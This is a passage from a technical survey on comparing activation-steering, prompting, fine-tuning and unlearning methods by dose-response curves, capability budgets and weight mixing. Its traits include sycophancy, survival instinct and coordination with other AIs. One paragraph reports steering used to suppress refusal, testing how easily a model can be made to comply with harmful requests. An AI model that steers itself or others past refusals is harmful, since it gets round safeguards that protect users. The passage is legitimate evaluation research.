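A sweep can estimate the EC50 only if it covers the range where the response changes. Pinto required at least five strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the midpoint inside the tested range. The logistic curve has four parameters, so detecting a poor fit takes at least five strengths. Of 25 pairs of sweeps from an earlier project of Pinto's, only one met the rule in both settings. In the earlier sweeps used to measure the ratio of effects, the strengths had clustered just below saturation, where the response hardly changes. For the new study, Pinto ran a small pilot to find the transition and then placed the strengths around it.

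Even a sweep that meets these requirements can miss the transition. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered GPT-2 (124 million weights) from aggressive toward calm text by adding a vector at every layer, at five strengths from 0.005 to 0.05 of the residual stream's length. A separate classifier put the probability of anger at 0.945 at a strength of 0.01 and at 0.041 at 0.02. The half-effect strength must lie between these two values, but the sweep can't show where, or how steep the curve is. Testing 0.012, 0.014, 0.016 and 0.018 would help, as would averaging over many prompts, because Jeong's model always picked the most likely token, so a tiny change in the scores can change the rest of an answer.

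Jeong also compared the perplexity of the steered text at the lowest and highest strengths. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 14.9 to 1,869.8 as the text became incoherent. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because the model had begun to repeat itself, and repetition is easy to predict. Perplexity fell even more in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, from 29.8 to 5.0, but Jeong classed that model's output as coherent. We therefore can't tell from a fall in perplexity alone whether the answers have collapsed, so it is necessary to read them.

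### When collapsed text spoils the fit

The sweep behind one of Pinto's fits went too far. In OLMo 2 7B, the vector's effect on refusals in the agent setting was almost complete at a coefficient of 30, although only 23% of the answers were coherent. At 43, the measured effect was zero, and only two of 200 answers were coherent. In chat, no answers were coherent at 43, so Pinto dropped that strength from the chat curve but kept it in the agent curve.

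The two surviving answers were too few to estimate their uncertainty. The software replaced the missing value with the smallest uncertainty it allowed, which gave the least reliable point the most weight. The fitted curve for the agent then sloped downward, and its midpoint was 37.1, between the last two strengths tested. According to the fit, the agent needed a coefficient 20.4 higher than chat did. Based on where each curve first crossed the halfway level, the agent needed a coefficient 3.6 lower than chat did. Pinto excluded this case from the conclusions and didn't treat either number as a correct estimate.

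Suppression sweeps are even more vulnerable, because incoherent answers contain no sycophancy. If a study counts every incoherent answer as free of the trait, the curve falls smoothly to zero and the method looks highly effective. Leaving out incoherent answers causes a different error, since the remaining ones may come from unusually easy prompts. It is safer to report the shares of answers at each strength that are coherent with the trait, coherent without it, and incoherent. The fit should use only strengths at which most answers are coherent.

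### A sweep on sycophancy

Kelkar and colleagues ran a suppression sweep with coefficients of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 in both directions in Gemma 2 27B, and 50, 100, 200 and 500 in Qwen 3 32B. They chose these ranges, which differ tenfold, by hand after seeing where each model broke down.

They used half of the questions to choose a coefficient for each vector, picking the one at which the vector's average log-probability difference was furthest from that of random vectors with the same coefficient. For CAA and the three critical roles, the chosen coefficient had a size of 2,000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen. The table shows how much sycophancy fell on the test questions, measured first by the log-probability difference and then by the percentage of sycophantic answers.

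| Vector | Gemma, log-probability | Gemma, rate (points) | Qwen, log-probability | Qwen, rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.88 | 8.9 | 1.97 | 20.9 |
| Skeptic | 0.71 | 9.6 | 1.82 | 18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | 0.52 | 8.7 | 2.27 | 16.6 |
| Judge | 0.56 | 9.3 | 1.70 | 4.4 |

Vectors can rank differently on the two measures. In Qwen, Devil's Advocate lowered the log-probability difference the most but ranked third in lowering the sycophancy rate. Judge lowered the log-probability difference almost as much as Skeptic but changed far fewer answers. Each measure therefore has its own dose-response curve, and an EC50 for one doesn't apply to the other.

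In Gemma, the average effect of the three roles stood out from that of random vectors at a coefficient of 1,000 and was most distinct at 2,000. The response in Qwen was steeper. But the sweeps tested only four strengths in each direction, one fewer than Pinto's minimum, and in Qwen some vectors broke the model at 500. The main results also use the same strength for every vector in the table, so they show how well Skeptic and CAA work at that strength, but not whether one is more potent or has higher efficacy.

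Kelkar and colleagues treated a setting as degraded when the sycophancy rate fell to about 50% and the log-probability difference approached that of random vectors. At +500, for example, the Pacifist vector made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth". The tuning rule didn't check for such failures and seems to have chosen +500 for Pacifist, which the team then left out of the main results. They also left degraded settings out of their dose-response plots. This keeps broken text from being counted as suppression, but it hides where each vector's usable range ends. It can also distort an average curve, because the average at a high strength may not include every vector. Marking the degraded points on the plot would avoid both problems.

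### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a trait rate is already so low that a stronger intervention can hardly lower it further. If a model shows a trait in 6 of 150 answers, a method that leaves 2 and another that leaves none differ by only two answers. Even zero out of 150 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The model's measured rate can fall by at most 4 percentage points, so a small reduction doesn't mean that the model resists suppression.

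The floor for a sycophancy rate can be well above zero. On the questions Kelkar and colleagues used, a model that ignored the user's opinion would still match it about half the time. With the four vectors in the table, Gemma's rates were between 50% and 51%, although the vectors' effects on the log-probability difference ranged from 0.52 to 0.88. A floor near 50% would produce this pattern, and may explain why the vectors look almost equally good by the sycophancy rate. Qwen's rates were still between 63% and 80%, which left room for the vectors to differ.

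Collapse would also produce a rate near 50%, so the rate can't distinguish collapse from successful suppression in Gemma. The log-probability difference can help, since it fell from 1.01 to about 0.30 with Skeptic but only to 0.86 on average with random vectors of the same strength.

Ceiling effects cause the same problem at the high end of the scale. Qwen's sycophancy rate started at 84%, so vectors meant to increase it could add at most 16 points. Kelkar and colleagues therefore consider Gemma better for testing effects in both directions.

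The best way to avoid a floor is to use prompts that often elicit the trait from the unaltered model, with the same prompts for every method. A continuous score can reveal differences that don't show up in the rate. Testing lower strengths also helps, because two methods may need very different strengths to reach the same floor.

### Calibrating each vector to its own threshold

Averaging over many vectors can hide how each one responds. Suppose two vectors both have a slope of 4, but one has an EC50 of 0.05 and the other an EC50 of 0.20. At η = 0.10, the first has 94% of its full effect and the second has 6%. The average is 50%, although neither vector is near half of its full effect. The average curve is also much flatter than either vector's own curve.

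McKenzie and colleagues studied how Llama 3.3 70B recovers from steering toward an unrelated topic. Recovery was possible only at intermediate strengths, because weak steering left the answers on topic and strong steering produced gibberish. The right strength varied widely among the SAE features they used as steering directions, so for each feature they searched for the strength at which the model's first attempts at an answer averaged 30 out of 100. Single scores were unreliable because most first attempts were either mostly on topic or completely derailed. The team therefore used a version of bisection designed for noisy measurements, which narrows the range as evidence accumulates.

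With these separate thresholds, the model restarted its answer in 7.4% of cases. The team also swept ten strengths, applying the same strength to all features at each step. The restart rate then peaked at only 2.7%, because any one strength was too high for some features and too low for others. That peak is only about six of 226 answers, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about 6%, is still below 7.4%.

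The sweep also showed that different outcomes peak at different strengths. New attempts were most common slightly below the average threshold. The share of new attempts that were better than the first was highest, at 83%, under even weaker steering. Anyone who tested only strong steering would have concluded that the model almost never recovers.

Thresholds can move when the model changes. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to correct itself and remeasured the thresholds for each version, so that every version started from equally damaged answers. Otherwise, a version that simply needed stronger steering could have seemed better at recovering.

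Suppression methods can't be compared on the outcome used to calibrate them, because calibration makes them equal on it. McKenzie and colleagues matched the quality of first attempts so they could compare what happened afterwards. If researchers calibrate every suppression vector to halve a model's sycophancy, they can compare only the vectors' side effects.

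## How are methods compared at the same capability loss?

Researchers can allow every method the same capability loss and compare how much of the trait remains, instead of calibrating every method to suppress the trait equally. Neither approach needs a shared unit of strength, because trait rate and capability loss can be measured for any method that changes a model.

To compare methods at equal capability loss, an evaluator runs each one at several strengths and measures the trait rate and the capability loss each time. Plotting trait rate against capability loss gives one curve per method. The evaluator then chooses a capability budget ε, the largest loss the comparison allows, and reads off the lowest trait rate that each method reaches within it.

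Suppose a model shows a trait in 60% of its answers, and two methods give these results:

| Strength | A: capability loss (points) | A: trait rate | B: capability loss (points) | B: trait rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 50% | 0.2 | 54% |
| Medium | 2 | 38% | 1 | 45% |
| High | 6 | 25% | 4 | 28% |

A has a lower trait rate than B in every row but also loses more capability, so comparing them row by row doesn't show which method is better. At a capability loss of 2 points, A's trait rate is 38%. B has no result at exactly 2 points, but a straight line between its medium and high strengths gives 39.3%. A's 1.3-point lead could easily be chance, since a trait rate near 40% measured on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points. At a loss of 4 points, B's trait rate is 28% and the straight-line estimate for A is 31.5%, so B leads.

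The straight lines are a guess about results at untested strengths. Using only the tested strengths avoids the guess but can distort the comparison more. At a budget of 2 points, B's best tested result is 45%, so A's lead grows from 1.3 to 7 points just because no tested strength of B loses about 2 points. The best solution is to run B again at strengths between medium and high until its loss is close to 2 points. Fitting a curve, as in the previous section, also works if enough strengths were tested.

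### When the curves cross

A method whose curve is lower at every loss is better at any budget. In the example, the curves cross at a loss of about 2.6 points, where both trait rates are about 36%. At higher losses, B is better. Between 0.5 and 2.6 points, the curves cross twice more, but the trait rates never differ by more than 1.4 points, so the methods are about equally good there.

When two methods' curves cross, anyone who chooses the budget after seeing the results can choose which method wins. Researchers should therefore set the budget in advance and also report results at a smaller and a larger budget.

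The reverse comparison fixes the trait rate and measures the capability loss from each method. Lowering the trait to 38% reduces capability by 2.0 points with A and 2.2 with B. Lowering it to 30% reduces capability by 4.5 points with A and 3.6 with B. This suits cases with a required trait rate, but it needs a target that both methods can reach. In the example, A reaches 25%, but B's lowest result is 28%.

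Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used steering vectors and prompts to induce 50 behaviours, such as deception, extraversion and talking like a pirate. For misaligned behaviours, such as sycophancy and deception, Llama 3.1 8B had an average trait score of 71.3 out of 100 with steering and 69.4 with prompting. By these scores alone, the two methods are about equally good.

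Steered answers were much worse than prompted ones. Across all 50 behaviours, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, while the prompted models, Llama and a version of GPT-4, scored 78.6 and 82.4. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These averages include impersonating public figures, which steering did badly, so steering may reduce answer quality less for misaligned behaviours alone.

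Bas and Novak also found that as the coefficient increased, the trait score rose and then fell, while relevance and coherence only fell. Past the peak, a stronger intervention therefore has a smaller effect and causes more capability loss. A setting is "dominated" if another setting has at least as large an effect with no more capability loss, and is better on at least one of the two. The remaining settings form the frontier, and only these matter for a comparison.

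### Which losses count?

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of this kind, tested 23 methods in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including activation steering, prompting and fine-tuning. The task was to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, so the study doesn't rank suppression methods, but it shows how much a comparison depends on the choice of side effects.

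The table gives results for six methods in the 2B model on English instructions. A judge model gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for relevance to the instruction.

| Method | How it works | Gain in concept score | Fall in relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | Another model writes a short instruction about the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| HyperSteer | A second network generates the steering vector | 0.79 | 0.34 |
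| LoRA | Training adds a small change to the weights | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| LoReFT | Training finds an edit to a small part of the activation space | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| A-PSR | A trained vector acts at every layer, with a strength that varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 |
| FLAS | A second network moves the activations toward the concept | 1.06 | 0.67 |

LoRA dominates HyperSteer and FLAS, with a larger gain and a smaller fall in relevance than either. LoRA, Prompt Steering, LoReFT and A-PSR form the frontier, and the best choice among them depends on how far relevance may fall. If the limit is 0.2, only Prompt Steering stays within it. LoRA is best at a limit of 0.35, LoReFT at 0.45 and A-PSR at 0.5. However, the table has only one strength for each method, the one with the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency. FLAS might do better at a lower strength.

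For their main result, Yang and colleagues varied the strengths of the adjustable methods and averaged eleven side effects, each rescaled to its range, in areas including fluency, knowledge, mathematics and social bias. In both models, no activation steering method scored higher on the concept than Prompt Steering without a larger average side effect. In the 9B model, for example, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 with an average side effect of 0.12.

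An average can hide a serious loss. If one measure falls by 55% of its range and the other ten don't change, the average loss is only 5%. Gains on some tests can also cancel losses on others. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved side-effect scores, and that these gains vanished or became losses when the steering direction was reversed. Limiting the loss on the worst test avoids both problems, but it doesn't account for how many other tests also got worse.

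The ranking of methods depended on which side effect was measured, more so in the 2B model than in the 9B model. It can also depend on the language of the prompts. In English, LoRA and HyperSteer lowered relevance by similar amounts (0.30 and 0.34). In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, LoRA lowered it by an average of 0.47 and HyperSteer by 0.72. Two methods matched on English capability tests may therefore do different amounts of damage in other languages.

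Differences between the two Gemma models are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20 because several of the methods had been designed for that layer. Layer 20 is at a relative depth of 0.80 in the 26-layer 2B model but 0.49 in the 42-layer 9B model.

Some methods also give only one point instead of a curve. Prompting has no strength setting, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the coefficient together with the vector to avoid searching for it afterwards. A prompt can still be compared by adjusting the other methods to match its loss. Multiplying a trained coefficient by factors such as 0.5 and 2 produces a curve. The next section covers the equivalent for methods that change weights.

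### Raj's capability budgets

Raj applied explicit budgets to both suppression and amplification. The study covers four instruction-tuned models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and seven behaviours:

- sycophancy
- refusal
- hallucination
- corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown)
- survival instinct
- myopic reward (preferring immediate rewards)
- coordination with other AI systems

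Steering each behaviour in both directions in each model gives 56 cases. The method was always CAA.

Raj chose the layer first, using only the effect on the behaviour. At that layer, Raj measured how each coefficient from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5, changed accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The rule uses the lower end, L, of the 95% confidence interval for each change:

C(α) = min(L_MMLU(α), L_ARC(α), L_HellaSwag(α))

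Raj set budgets (ε) for capability loss of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A steering coefficient α qualifies under a budget if the change in capability, C(α), is at least −ε. For each budget, Raj chose the qualifying coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour, or left the model unsteered if none helped.

This rule is stricter than a limit on the measured loss. Suppose accuracy falls by 1.5 points on one test, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.6 points. The coefficient fails a 2-point budget because the true loss could plausibly be 2.6 points.

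A budget of 1 point is very hard to meet under this rule. If an intervention corrects 2.5% of a model's answers to 1,500 questions and makes another 2.5% wrong, accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence interval extends to about −1.1 points, so the intervention fails. Raj acknowledges that the results at 1 point may partly reflect this uncertainty instead of actual damage.

After fixing the layers and coefficients, Raj tested them on new questions. An intervention passed only if it clearly changed the behaviour in the intended direction and met the same capability rule.

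| Budget | Cases with a qualifying intervention (of 56) | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates leave out cases in which the model stayed unsteered. As a share of all 56 cases, survival was 16% at a budget of 1 point, 71% at 3 points and 77% at 5 points. Most of the improvement came from raising the budget from 1 point to 3.

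At the 1-point budget, capability loss was the main reason for failure. The effect on the behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, but only 9 met the capability rule again. Across all budgets, the average change in the probability of the matching answer was almost the same on the new questions (12.4 points) as on those used for selection (12.5 points).

Some of these failures are predictable because the selection rule favors strong interventions that only just qualify. On new questions, an intervention exactly at the limit is about as likely to fall over it as under it, and it has to pass all three tests. A failure means that the new data didn't confirm the claim, not that the loss was shown to exceed the budget. Selecting with a budget of 2 points and confirming with 3 would leave some margin.

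Survival also varied by model. At 1 point, four of Mistral's five qualifying interventions survived, but none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, survival ranged from 8 of 14 in Mistral to 12 of 14 in Qwen2.5. MMLU usually had the lowest bound in Llama 3.1, and HellaSwag often did in the other models. A study that used only one of these tests could have allowed much stronger interventions in some models than in others.

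Raj studied only CAA, so the survival rates can't show whether CAA is better or worse than other methods. Random directions that disturbed the models equally had almost no effect on the behaviours, which shows that the CAA vectors capture something specific. However, fine-tuning or removing a direction could still suppress the behaviours more at the same capability loss. To rank the methods, a study would apply Raj's protocol to each one, with the same budget and questions, and compare the trait rates on held-out data.

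Raj chose the layer before measuring capability, so a layer with a slightly smaller effect but much less damage could not be selected. The language-steering results from *CLaS-Bench* suggest that this matters, because the same coefficient ruined the text at early layers but did little harm at later ones. A comparison of methods should instead search over layers and strengths together, using the capability budget from the start.

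### Damage outside the protected tests

A budget limits the loss only on the tests it includes. The interventions that Raj selected under a 3-point budget also lowered GSM8K scores by about 10 points and raised perplexity by 6.6% on average. Both kinds of damage tended to increase with relative strength η, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for the logarithm of perplexity and 0.57 for the loss on GSM8K. Interventions that met the same budget could therefore do very different amounts of damage on other tests. A comparison of methods should leave at least one capability test out of the selection and report its results for every method.

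Suppression can also fail to carry over to new material. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. Suppression reduced sycophancy in seven of eight tests, and the effect was statistically clear in six. In Llama 3.1, the vector from research questions lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer by 26.4 points on research questions but only 7.0 on political ones. In Mistral, the vector from research questions slightly increased agreement on political questions.

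The results were less consistent when the models wrote full answers. Raj gave each model 24 prompts per behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered to suppress | Unsteered | Steered to amplify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

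Sycophancy fell substantially. But the vectors that suppressed hallucination on multiple-choice questions seemed to increase it in written answers. The increase was small, and Raj didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings, so it is safer to conclude only that there is no evidence that the vectors suppress hallucination in written answers.

Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to stop writing. With refusal suppressed, 7 of its 24 answers were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens, as were 5 of 24 with hallucination amplified. Raj removed these prompts before scoring, so the averages exclude these failures. MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag couldn't detect them either, because they only compare the probabilities of given answers and never require the model to write its own.

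Suppressing one trait can change others. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used five steering methods to reduce hallucination, bias or refusal, and measured the effects across nine areas of behaviour. They suppressed refusal to test how easily steering can make a model comply with harmful requests. Scores on reasoning tests, including ARC-Challenge, changed by less than 2 points on average. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed by about 5 points in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and by more than 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. An intervention could therefore stay within a limit on capability loss, as measured by reasoning tests, while making the model more sycophantic.

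Raj found smaller effects between the seven behaviours. At η = 0.20, steering one behaviour changed another by an average of 3.6 points at a relative depth of about 0.42, and by 0.6–1.6 points at the other depths tested. The similarity between two behaviours' vectors only weakly predicted how much steering one changed the other, so these side effects have to be measured directly.

### When models start from different scores

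The same loss in points can mean different things in different models. On questions with four options, guessing gives a score of about 25%. A model that scores 45% is 20 points above chance, so a fall of 3 points removes 15% of its above-chance score. For a model that scores 85%, the same fall removes only 5%. In general, with a₀ for the accuracy before the intervention, a₁ for the accuracy after it and c for chance,

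relative loss = (a₀ − a₁)/(a₀ − c)

A 5% limit on relative loss would allow the first model to lose 1 point and the second to lose 3.

One justification for this correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, so that it knows a share (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. If a model's accuracy falls from 45% to 42%, that share falls from 26.7% to 22.7%. If a stronger model's accuracy falls from 85% to 82%, the share falls from 80% to 76%. Both models lose 4 points of knowledge, but the weaker one started with much less. Real models can also rule out some options or prefer certain letters, so this is only an approximation.

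Other measures lead to different conclusions. In absolute terms, both models get three more questions wrong out of every 100. But the stronger model's error rate rises by 20% (from 15 to 18 questions), while the weaker model's rises by 5% (from 55 to 58). The relative loss in accuracy is most useful for comparing how much of each model's ability remains, while the number of extra errors matters more to someone who has to rely on the answers. A comparison between models should report the raw accuracies so that readers can calculate both.

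Within one model, the correction can change which method wins if the comparison uses several tests, but not if it uses only one, because it then divides every loss by the same number. Suppose a model scores 85% on one four-choice test and 45% on another. Method P lowers these scores by 3 points and 1 point, and method Q by 1 point and 3 points. Both have a worst loss of 3 points. As a share of the model's score above chance (25%), P loses 5% on each test, while Q loses 1.7% on the first and 15% on the second.

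The correction also magnifies noise when a model scores close to chance. An uncertainty of 1 point is 1.7% of the above-chance score for a model that scores 85%, 5% for one that scores 45% and 50% for one that scores 27%. A model that scores 27% can also fall only 2 points before it reaches chance, so the test can't detect damage. Researchers should choose tests on which every unaltered model scores well above chance.

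Trait rates need a similar correction in comparisons between models. In the study by Kelkar and colleagues, the floor for the sycophancy rate is about 50%. Gemma started 9.7 points above that floor and Qwen started 34 points above it. The CAA vector lowered the rate by 8.9 points in Gemma and 20.9 in Qwen, which removed 92% of Gemma's excess over the floor and 61% of Qwen's. After the correction, the vector's effect is larger in Gemma, even though the raw drop was larger in Qwen. The study didn't measure general capability, so the correction can't show that the suppression was equally harmless in both models.

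### Can a single ratio replace the curves?

Dividing a method's effect by its side effects gives one number and avoids having to choose a budget. Siu and colleagues report such a ratio for each method, model and target. Let y be a test score between 0 and 1 before steering and y' the score after it, with 1 as complete success. The two parts of the ratio are

effectiveness = average of (y' − y)/(1 − y)

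entanglement = √(average of (y' − y)²)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, averaged over tests of the target behaviour. Entanglement measures how much all other behaviours change, averaged over tests of those behaviours.

The ratio can be high even when a method barely works. LAT, which adds directions at several layers, had a ratio of 8.37 for bias in Qwen2.5 7B, although even the successful interventions on bias achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement. ACE, which resets a direction to its typical level, had a lower ratio of 7.91 when it suppressed refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, but it achieved more than half of the possible change. These figures imply that LAT's side effects were below about 2.4 points and ACE's above about 6, but the ratios alone don't show that ACE had a far larger effect.

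Methods A and B from the beginning of this section have the same problem. Dividing the fall in the trait by the capability loss gives ratios of 20, 11 and 5.8 for A at its three strengths, and 30, 15 and 8 for B. The highest ratio is for B at low strength, which lowers the trait only from 60% to 54%. If the fall in the trait is divided by off-target KL instead, the ratio can grow without limit, because halving the strength of a weak intervention reduces KL by a larger factor than the effect and roughly doubles the ratio. Choosing the strength with the highest ratio would then favor an intervention with almost no effect.

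Negative ratios are even harder to interpret. Steering that makes the target behaviour worse might have an effectiveness of −0.02. An entanglement of 0.02 would then give a ratio of −1, while an entanglement of 0.10 would give −0.2, so the intervention with five times the side effects would have the higher ratio. Several of the reported ratios are negative, including −0.96 for ACE when it targeted hallucination in Gemma. An effectiveness of zero gives a ratio of zero no matter how much damage the method does.

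The formula for entanglement also counts improvements as side effects, because squaring removes the sign. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 along a principal component, the main direction of variation in its activations, it hallucinated less and some of its social behaviours improved. These improvements lowered the ratio to 1.76. Entanglement therefore measures how selective a method is and can't be used as a measure of capability loss.

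The ratio also adjusts improvements for the baseline score but leaves side effects in raw points. An improvement of 5 points counts as 0.5 if the score starts at 90%, but only 0.1 if it starts at 50%. Siu and colleagues have good reasons for both choices. Gains are harder to achieve near the top of the scale, and dividing side effects by the baseline could make trivial changes look enormous. But the same gain in points, with the same side effects, can then have a ratio five times as high in one model as in another.

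Plotting effectiveness against entanglement keeps the information that the ratio loses. Siu and colleagues plotted three versions of their methods this way. The standard version discarded settings with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions, the second had no such limit, and the third also had no limit but steered only when a prompt resembled the target behaviour. For refusal, averaged over the methods, the third version was about as effective as the second but had fewer side effects, close to those of the first. For bias, the third version did worse, because the test questions resembled ordinary instructions and the steering often switched on when it shouldn't have.

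## How are methods that change weights brought to the same capability loss?

An evaluator can lower a steering vector's coefficient until the capability loss is within the allowed limit. Fine-tuning and other methods that change weights have no such setting while the model runs, so weakening their effect normally requires retraining the model.

Research on unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest, offers a way to avoid this problem. Each unlearned model gets a forget score, which measures how much of the target knowledge remains, and a retention score, which measures performance on other material. A good method produces a low forget score and a high retention score. For a trait such as sycophancy, the rate at which the model shows the trait would replace the forget score, and capability tests would measure retention.

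### Mixing the weights before and after

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, proposed a way to weaken a method after training has finished. It mixes the original weights, θ_before, with the trained ones, θ_after:

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after

At λ = 0 this is the original model and at λ = 1 the trained one. In between, it is the same as scaling the whole weight change by λ. The evaluator then chooses the largest λ that keeps retention, R, at a target share τ of its original value:

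λ* = max{λ : R(θ_λ) ≥ τR(θ_before)}

Retention usually falls steadily as λ rises, so the evaluator can find λ* by repeatedly halving the interval, as when searching for a chosen off-target KL. Once every method has about the same retention, the evaluator can compare forget scores directly. Wang, Han and colleagues call this procedure "unlearning with control".

Suppose a model has a retention score of 80 and a forget score of 70 before training. Method A lowers them to 50 and 5, and method B lowers them to 74 and 30. A forgets more but loses five times as much retention. To compare them at 95% of the original retention, the evaluator mixes each trained model's weights with the original weights until retention is 76. The forget scores are then 40 for A and 38 for B, so A no longer has its 25-point lead.

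If the retention and forget scores both changed linearly with λ, A would reach a retention of 76 at λ = 0.13 with a forget score of 61, and B would reach it at λ = 0.67 with a forget score of 43. Real scores may not change linearly, so the evaluator has to measure them on the mixed models. The two values of λ are very different, so λ is no better than a raw coefficient as a shared unit of strength.

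### How calibration changed the rankings

Wang, Han and colleagues tested six methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They used versions of Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B that had learned these answers, and had each method remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They measured retention on 400 other questions not used in the unlearning.

Both scores use extraction strength:

ES = 1 − k/n

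Here n is the number of tokens in the correct answer, and k is the number of opening tokens the model needs to complete the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. Wang, Han and colleagues chose this measure over four others because it was the most reliable overall when they attacked the models, for example by briefly retraining them on the removed answers.

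The table shows four of the methods applied to Llama 2 7B with 5% of the material removed. The original model had a retention of 0.828 and a forget score of 0.774.

| Method | What the training does | Retention / forget score before mixing | Retention / forget score after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | Makes the target answers less likely | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.778 / 0.703 |
| RMU | Pushes activations on target texts toward a random vector | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.711 / 0.403 |
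| KL | Adds to GA a penalty for changing predictions on other material | 0.199 / 0.000 | 0.721 / 0.095 |
| NPO | Works like KL, but eases off as an answer becomes unlikely | 0.499 / 0.089 | 0.721 / 0.110 |

Before mixing, GA, RMU and KL looked perfect when judged only by forget score, but GA and RMU had destroyed the model. After mixing, KL had the lowest forget score of the six methods and GA had the highest.

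In Phi-1.5, GA instead had the lowest forget score, 0.30, compared with 0.38–0.45 for the other methods. But its score on paraphrased versions of the answers barely changed, from 0.237 to 0.235. Wang, Han and colleagues suspect that GA overfitted, which would mean it mostly unlearned the exact wording.

The matching was also imprecise. The target for Llama was 90%, or 0.745, but KL, NPO and RMU ended below it and GA ended above it. In Phi-1.5, where the target was 95%, KL and NPO had the same forget score (0.377), but NPO was better because it kept all of its retention and KL kept only 86%. The targets may have been missed because the published search procedure returns the last λ it tried, even if that mix missed the target. It should return the last λ that met the target, and a comparison should always report both forget and retention scores.

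Mixing can only weaken a method. When Wang, Han and colleagues lowered the target for Llama to 40%, or 0.33, five methods ended with a retention of 0.30–0.35 and NPO with 0.54. The fully trained NPO model had a retention of 0.50, so NPO would have needed more training to reach the target.

They report that the ranking of methods stayed the same at every target, but in their Llama results GA ranked third at targets of 40% and 60% and last at 90%. As with capability budgets, the choice of target can determine which method ranks first.

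### Three retention targets

Reporting several targets shows whether a result depends on one of them, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *GRU*. GRU, short for gradient rectified unlearning, is an addition to other training methods. At each step it computes the gradient of the unlearning loss, g_u, and the gradient of the loss on retained examples, g_r. If the two conflict (g_u·g_r < 0), it replaces g_u with

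g_u' = g_u − (g_u·g_r / ‖g_r‖²)g_r

This removes the part of the update that would harm performance on the retained examples, much as directional removal takes one direction out of the residual stream.

Wang, Wang and colleagues added GRU to GA and NPO in Phi-1.5. They then mixed each trained model with the original to restore 85%, 90% and 95% of the original's utility, a combined score for performance on material other than the target. The table shows the results for removing 5% of TOFU. The forgetting score is the logarithm of a statistical measure of how closely the answers resemble those of a model trained without the target material. The best score is zero, and the original model scored −28.8.

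| Retention target | GA | GA with GRU | NPO | NPO with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 | −8.6 | −15.7 | −9.5 |
| 90% | −28.1 | −15.2 | −20.1 | −12.9 |
| 95% | −28.1 | −18.8 | −25.0 | −14.0 |

GRU improved both methods at every target, and did so again with 10% of the material removed. The best combination was GA with GRU at the 85% target and NPO with GRU at the stricter targets. The lead at 85% is small and the table gives no margins of error, so it could be chance.

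Suppression was also considerably worse at high retention. Before mixing, NPO with GRU scored −0.9, almost the same as a model that had never seen the material, but it kept only 76% of its utility. At 95% retention, it scored −14.0.

The results for GA show that the largest λ may not be the best choice. Fully trained GA had a utility of zero and scored −28.1, hardly better than the original model, because broken answers don't resemble those of a retrained model either. The mix at 85% retention scored −22.0, better than both. With a forgetting measure like this one, evaluators should test several values of λ within the target and choose the one that scores best.

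### Mixed models and retrained models

A mixed model differs from the one a method would produce if researchers had tuned it for the target. They could reach 90% retention by using fewer steps or a lower learning rate, and that training would probably not follow the straight line between θ_before and θ_after. Mixing may therefore underrate methods, some more than others.

This happened with KL in Llama 2 7B. Wang, Han and colleagues stopped KL training after different numbers of epochs (passes through the data), then mixed each model back toward 90% retention.

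| Epochs before mixing | Retention | Forget score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.581 |
| 2 | 0.793 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.740 | 0.005 |
| 5 (full run) | 0.721 | 0.095 |

Stopping after three epochs gave a much lower forget score than the full run and higher retention. The improvement of 0.09 is six times KL's lead over NPO in the earlier comparison, so that lead is weak evidence that KL is the better method. Raising KL's batch size from 12 to 16 examples also changed the forget score, from 0.06 to 0.52, but part of this difference comes from poor matching, since retention was 0.68 with 12 examples and 0.78 with 16.

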